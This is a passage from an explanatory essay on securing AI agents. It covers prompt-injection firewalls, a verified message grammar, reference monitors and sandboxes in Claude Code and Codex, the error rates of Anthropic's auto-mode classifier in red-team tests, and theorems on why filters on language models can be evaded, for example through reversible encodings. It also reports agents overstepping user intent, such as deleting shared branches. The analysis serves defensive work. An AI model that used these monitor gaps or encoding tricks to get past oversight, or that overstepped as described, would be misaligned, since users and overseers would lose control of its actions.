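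Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on ConVerse, a set of 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. For travel planning with GPT-5, attempts to manipulate the assistant succeeded 55.3% of the time without protection and 1.1% with the translating firewall. A second firewall makes the user's data less specific, for example by replacing a home address with a region. With both firewalls, attempts to extract private information succeeded 7.8% of the time instead of 88.5%. The quality of the travel plans, as judged by GPT-5, rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered somewhat fewer of the required goals with the firewalls, but the difference was within the margin of error.

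This is a much better trade-off than in the banking results, probably because travel offers consist mostly of prices, dates and categories. The other agent still chooses the values, though, so Abdelnabi and colleagues overstate the protection when they say that manipulation has no channel. The agent can invent a price, or offer a genuine product that the user doesn't need. Offers of unsuitable products caused about three-quarters of the remaining manipulation failures. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sales talk may even make a false offer harder to recognise.

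O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, sets out the rules of CBCL, the extensible message language from the 2026 LangSec workshop. It has eight basic message types, including `tell`, `ask` and `reply`. Agents can define further types, called dialects, and send the definitions to one another. The software accepts a new dialect only if it follows three rules:

- **No recursion:** a definition cannot refer to itself, directly or through other definitions.
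- **Limited resources:** a message can nest at most 64 levels deep and expand to at most 8,192 characters, and verification must take no more than a second.
- **A fixed core:** no dialect can redefine the eight basic types.

O'Connor proved 176 theorems about CBCL in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Among other things, they show that the parser always finishes, that it accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows, and that adding dialects with unique names keeps the language deterministic context-free. Two programs that implement the grammar correctly will therefore find the same structure in every message.

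The theorems do not cover what messages mean or what tools do in response. A language model may still follow an ordinary sentence that it reads in a `tell` message, although O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses a root cause of prompt injection because its parser never confuses instructions with data. CBCL only marks where such text begins and ends, while the travel firewall removes it. O'Connor measured the parser's speed and its handling of malicious definitions, but not whether using CBCL changes how many tasks agents complete.

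### Work that does not fit a small grammar

CBCL's rules prevent a dialect from performing some ordinary operations, such as adding up the items on an invoice, flattening a list of arbitrary depth, or checking that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. Agents have to do these things in separate code that the proofs do not cover. Abdelnabi and colleagues likewise expect their firewall to work less well for general problem-solving, code generation and open-ended collaboration, where more of the content has to be free text. For example, an assistant could not work on a program if every string in it were replaced with a label.

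Programming is an extreme case because the agent writes code in a general-purpose language. Even if a coding agent had only two tools, one to edit files and one to run the tests, it could still write any code into a file and have the test tool run it.

Constrained decoding can also require those contents to be valid Python. This prevents syntax errors, but a valid program can still delete files outside the project. A stricter grammar that excluded every such program would also exclude some harmless ones. Otherwise, its parser could determine exactly which programs delete those files, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

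## Does it help to check effects or meaning instead of text?

A coding agent can keep its shell and still be unable to delete files outside the project if the check happens when a program tries to delete a file, not when the model writes a command. Checking effects this way gives firm guarantees, but only about effects the operating system can recognise. Whether an action breaks a rule such as "don't share anything confidential" depends on what the action means, and a harness can use a second model to judge that. The second model can handle many cases that no pattern covers, but it also makes mistakes.

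### Stopping a program at the forbidden step

A program can delete a file only through a system call, which is a request to the operating system. This is true of installers and Python scripts as well as `rm`. Chen and Lin found dozens of commands that delete files, but an operating system has only a few system calls that do so.

A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use something protected. In the running example it needs a single rule, which is to refuse any request to remove a file outside the project folder. When the agent runs a script, the check works like this:

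1. The script starts. The monitor makes no attempt to predict what it will do.
2. The script computes, reads files and starts other programs. The monitor lets these steps pass and applies the same rule to the new programs.
3. The script asks the operating system to remove a file. By now the shell has filled in any variables and abbreviations, so the request identifies one particular file.
4. The monitor compares the file's location with the project folder and refuses the request if the file is outside.

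This rule is a prohibition, like an entry in a denylist, but it is complete. Every command that deletes a file outside the project leads to a request that the monitor checks, even if nobody anticipated the command. The rule does not block other deletions. A parser differential cannot occur, because the operating system checks the same request it would carry out.

The monitor avoids the halting problem because it waits for a script to request a forbidden deletion instead of predicting whether the script ever will.

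The disadvantage of waiting is that the refusal may come halfway through a job, after the script has changed other things. A program can also destroy a file's contents by overwriting them instead of deleting the file, so sandboxes for agents usually prevent all writing outside certain folders, including deletion.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of any monitor that observes a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider treats a run as a sequence of steps, which may be infinite, and shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

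1. Each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, regardless of what happens in other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. They state that a particular bad thing never happens. "The agent deletes nothing outside the project" is a safety property, but "the agent puts back every file it moves" is not, because after any number of steps the agent might still put the file back. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. Monitors that can insert or hold back steps, instead of only stopping the program, can enforce somewhat more.

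A monitor can't even enforce every safety property. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, because it can't stop time from passing. The monitor also has to receive every relevant step, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor.

To enforce a rule about a sequence of steps, a monitor has to remember something about the past. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, for which two states are enough:

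| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| no file read so far | allow, and change state | allow | allow |
| file read | allow | refuse | allow |

The rule works only if the definition of "sends a message" includes every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Denylists of commands have the same problem, but it is much smaller for system calls, because the operating system's developers decide which calls exist. Checking system calls also adds little overhead, since a program already has to stop and call the operating system to open or delete a file. A monitor that examined every instruction would slow the program down a lot.

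### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox applies this kind of monitoring to the commands an agent runs. Anthropic documents one for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describe the equivalent for Codex. In both products the limits also apply to any program that a command starts. The defaults differ:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on from the start? | no, the user has to turn it on | yes, in the default permissions mode |
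| Where can commands write? | the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | the working folder and temporary folders |
| Can commands use the network? | only to reach approved sites, and the list starts empty | no |
| What has separate controls? | built-in file and web tools, hooks and add-on servers | web search and connected apps |

While either sandbox is running with these settings, no command inside it can delete a file elsewhere on the disk, whatever program it uses. But Anthropic lets sandboxed commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that contain passwords, so users have to block access to those files themselves.

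Both companies also protect certain files inside the folders where commands can write. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the files that Claude Code loads its settings and hooks from, because a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions. Codex makes its own configuration folder read-only for commands. These exceptions help meet Schneider's requirement that the program be unable to alter the monitor.

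Claude Code still relies on text to decide whether some commands run in its sandbox. Some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside it, so users can list patterns for commands that should run outside, where they have the user's full access. Claude Code compares these patterns with the text of the command the model writes. If a pattern fails to match, the command stays in the sandbox, but a pattern that is too broad removes the protection from commands the user never considered. Claude can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and an ordinary allow rule that matches the command approves the rerun without a prompt. Users can turn off these reruns.

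If the sandbox can't start, for example because required software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has set it to exit instead. That default is convenient, but it goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing when in doubt.

### What the boundary leaves out

A sandbox around shell commands does not stop an agent from deleting a customer's records through a connected app. The harness has to check such calls separately, and it may have little information about what they do. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval for a call to a connected app if the app's developer has labelled the tool as destructive, so the check depends on the label being correct.

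An operating system also works with files, processes and connections, not the customers, contracts and secrets that people care about. Schneider calls these concepts a coarse basis for security rules, which often makes the rules approximations. If an agent has permission to contact a database server, requests to read one row and to delete a million both travel over a permitted connection. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can let confidential data leak, and that by default its sandbox checks the site's name but not the contents of encrypted traffic.

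Confidentiality is difficult for a deeper reason, which is that whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. Suppose an agent reads a file of salaries and then writes to a colleague, "The meeting is at three." The message reveals nothing if the agent would have sent it whatever the file contained, but it gives something away if the agent would have written "four" had the salaries been higher. The agent's steps are identical in both cases. Rules about the flow of information therefore fail Schneider's first condition, and no monitor that observes only one run can enforce them exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file, but that would also stop the agent from reading a public document and emailing a summary.

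### Prohibitions written in words

Sometimes neither the command nor its effect shows whether an action is acceptable. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal records, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command with the same effect would have been acceptable if the user had asked the agent to delete the shared branches.

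In auto mode, the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, makes this decision. Anthropic gives it more than twenty rules in ordinary language. They forbid, for instance, irreversibly destroying data, weakening security monitoring, and sending internal data to outsiders. Exceptions allow routine work, such as installing packages that the project already lists. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by what it does, however the command looks, and to treat anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it.

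The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so the explanations can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But without this text, the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a value the agent looked up from one it made up. Claude Code doesn't run the classifier on built-in read-only tools or on edits to files inside the project.

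The check has two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no answer and errs on the side of blocking. Only if it objects does a slower second stage reason about the action and make the final decision. Anthropic tested the system on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial leaks missed |
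|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through dangerous actions that the first caught. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from few cases. If it represents nine misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

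Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct refusals, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Anthropic makes this tolerable by letting the session continue after a refusal. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to the user.

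In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### How much the error rate depends on the test

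In Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode's classifier let through, so adding their review would have prevented about 5% of its misses.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

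*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises a test in which auto mode did much worse. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, with authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions were of a kind that never goes to the classifier, but even among the kind that does, it missed 70.3%. This doesn't contradict the 17% from ordinary work, because the test cases were built around the question of consent that Anthropic had already identified as the main weakness. A judge has no single error rate, because the rate depends heavily on which cases it is given.

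Very good results need the same caution. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

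The comparison is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewing model. The reviewer and the sandbox together account for that improvement, because full access removes both. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that the reviewer replaces the user's approval at the sandbox boundary. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review. According to OpenAI, if the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, since the operating system handles the effects it can recognise and the model judges only what remains.

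### Firm rules among reasons

A classifier that considers the reasons for an action can approve it for a bad reason. Anthropic has therefore added hard denials to auto mode for actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. These include leaking data by default, and organisations can add others. Someone who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

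Anthropic made a similar choice for the model itself. In January 2026 it announced a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training. The constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It influences which actions the model tends to choose, so it works before the agent writes a tool call and doesn't involve the harness.

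With a firm rule, the model doesn't have to decide whether a reason is good enough or a permission is clear enough. That should help, since mistaken consent caused most of the classifier's misses. But the model still has to recognise that an action falls under the rule, so a firm rule in words is only as reliable as the model that applies it, unlike a deny rule that a harness compares with text. A firm rule also gives up the main advantage of judgement, which is being able to allow justified exceptions.

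### Theorems about filters on language models

Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but two groups of researchers have proved, each under strong assumptions, that filters on language models have limits that no improvement would remove.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, first apply Rice's theorem to filters on models that write programs. They acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to outputs of limited length and computers with limited memory, so they prove a second theorem that does. It concerns filters that judge the meaning of a model's output, and it assumes that:

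- The model can apply any reversible encoding that a user describes.
- The filter doesn't know which encodings the user can reverse.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version that the recipient can turn back into the original.

Let *P* be the set of permitted outputs up to some maximum length. The theorem states that *P* contains either every output or none:

1. Suppose that *P* contains a text *p* but not another text *q*.
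2. Some reversible encoding turns *q* into *p*.
3. The recipient may be able to reverse it. For that recipient, *p* conveys the forbidden text *q*, so the filter must forbid *p* as well.
4. This contradicts the supposition that *P* contains *p*.

The theorem's result depends mostly on the third assumption. Under it, a filter would have to block "Good morning" because two people might have agreed on a secret meaning for it, and no practical filter tries to meet that standard. The theorem does identify a real difficulty with secrets, much like the one in the salary example, because what a message reveals depends on more than the message itself. It has less bearing on actions, because the operating system interprets a request to delete a file in one known way rather than through a privately agreed code.

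Glukhov and colleagues note that permitting only a fixed set of approved inputs and outputs could avoid much of the risk, but would make the model less useful. *Position* (Glukhov et al., 2024) develops this into a proposal for filters that check form instead of meaning and can offer guarantees. Action grammars also give up some usefulness to reduce risk.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base the limits in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* on computing time. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that someone can set quickly but that take a chosen amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them. In the best-known candidate, the solver squares a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Anyone who knows the prime factors of *n* can take a shortcut, but as far as mathematicians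 know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

Under this assumption, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The filter may have been trained by trying prompts on the model, but it has no access to the model's internal workings. The proof depends on the model having time to do calculations that the faster filter cannot finish.

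That gap is realistic. The later version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers generally use small models as filters because large ones add delay and cost. Its example is Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models it might protect.

A second theorem covers filters on a model's output and holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For every language model, there is another with a similar running time that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. The researchers construct the measure of harm for the proof, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Ball and colleagues have in mind harms that emerge only later, such as those of a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Deleting a file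 is different, because the operating system can recognise the harm when it receives the request.

Both theorems show that a troublesome model exists, but not that any model in use is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that an outside body's filter would have to work for every model, including badly behaved ones. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters alone, but a weaker one for a company that reviews its own models and can examine their internal workings. The 2025 paper's broader conclusion, that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, goes further than the theorems and does not appear in the abstract of the 2026 version.

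### A judge's mistakes and a pattern's mistakes

A judge model can assess a program it hasn't encountered before. If an agent writes a script that deletes the user's photographs, a denylist may have no pattern that matches it, but a judge model that reads the script can usually identify what it does. The gaps that Chen and Lin counted in real denylists should therefore be much less of a problem for a judge model.

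With a classifier, however, the user can't be sure what the check will do. A pattern gives the same result for the same text every time, so a user can try a command once and rely on the result. A classifier's decision also depends on the conversation, so it may block a deletion today and allow the same one tomorrow because of a remark the user made an hour earlier. The user also can't find a classifier's gaps by reading its rules.

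Changing a judge can also reopen an old gap, whereas a new deny rule only adds to what a denylist blocks. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and that Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but users who had relied on the classifier to block one of the newly missed attacks lost that protection.
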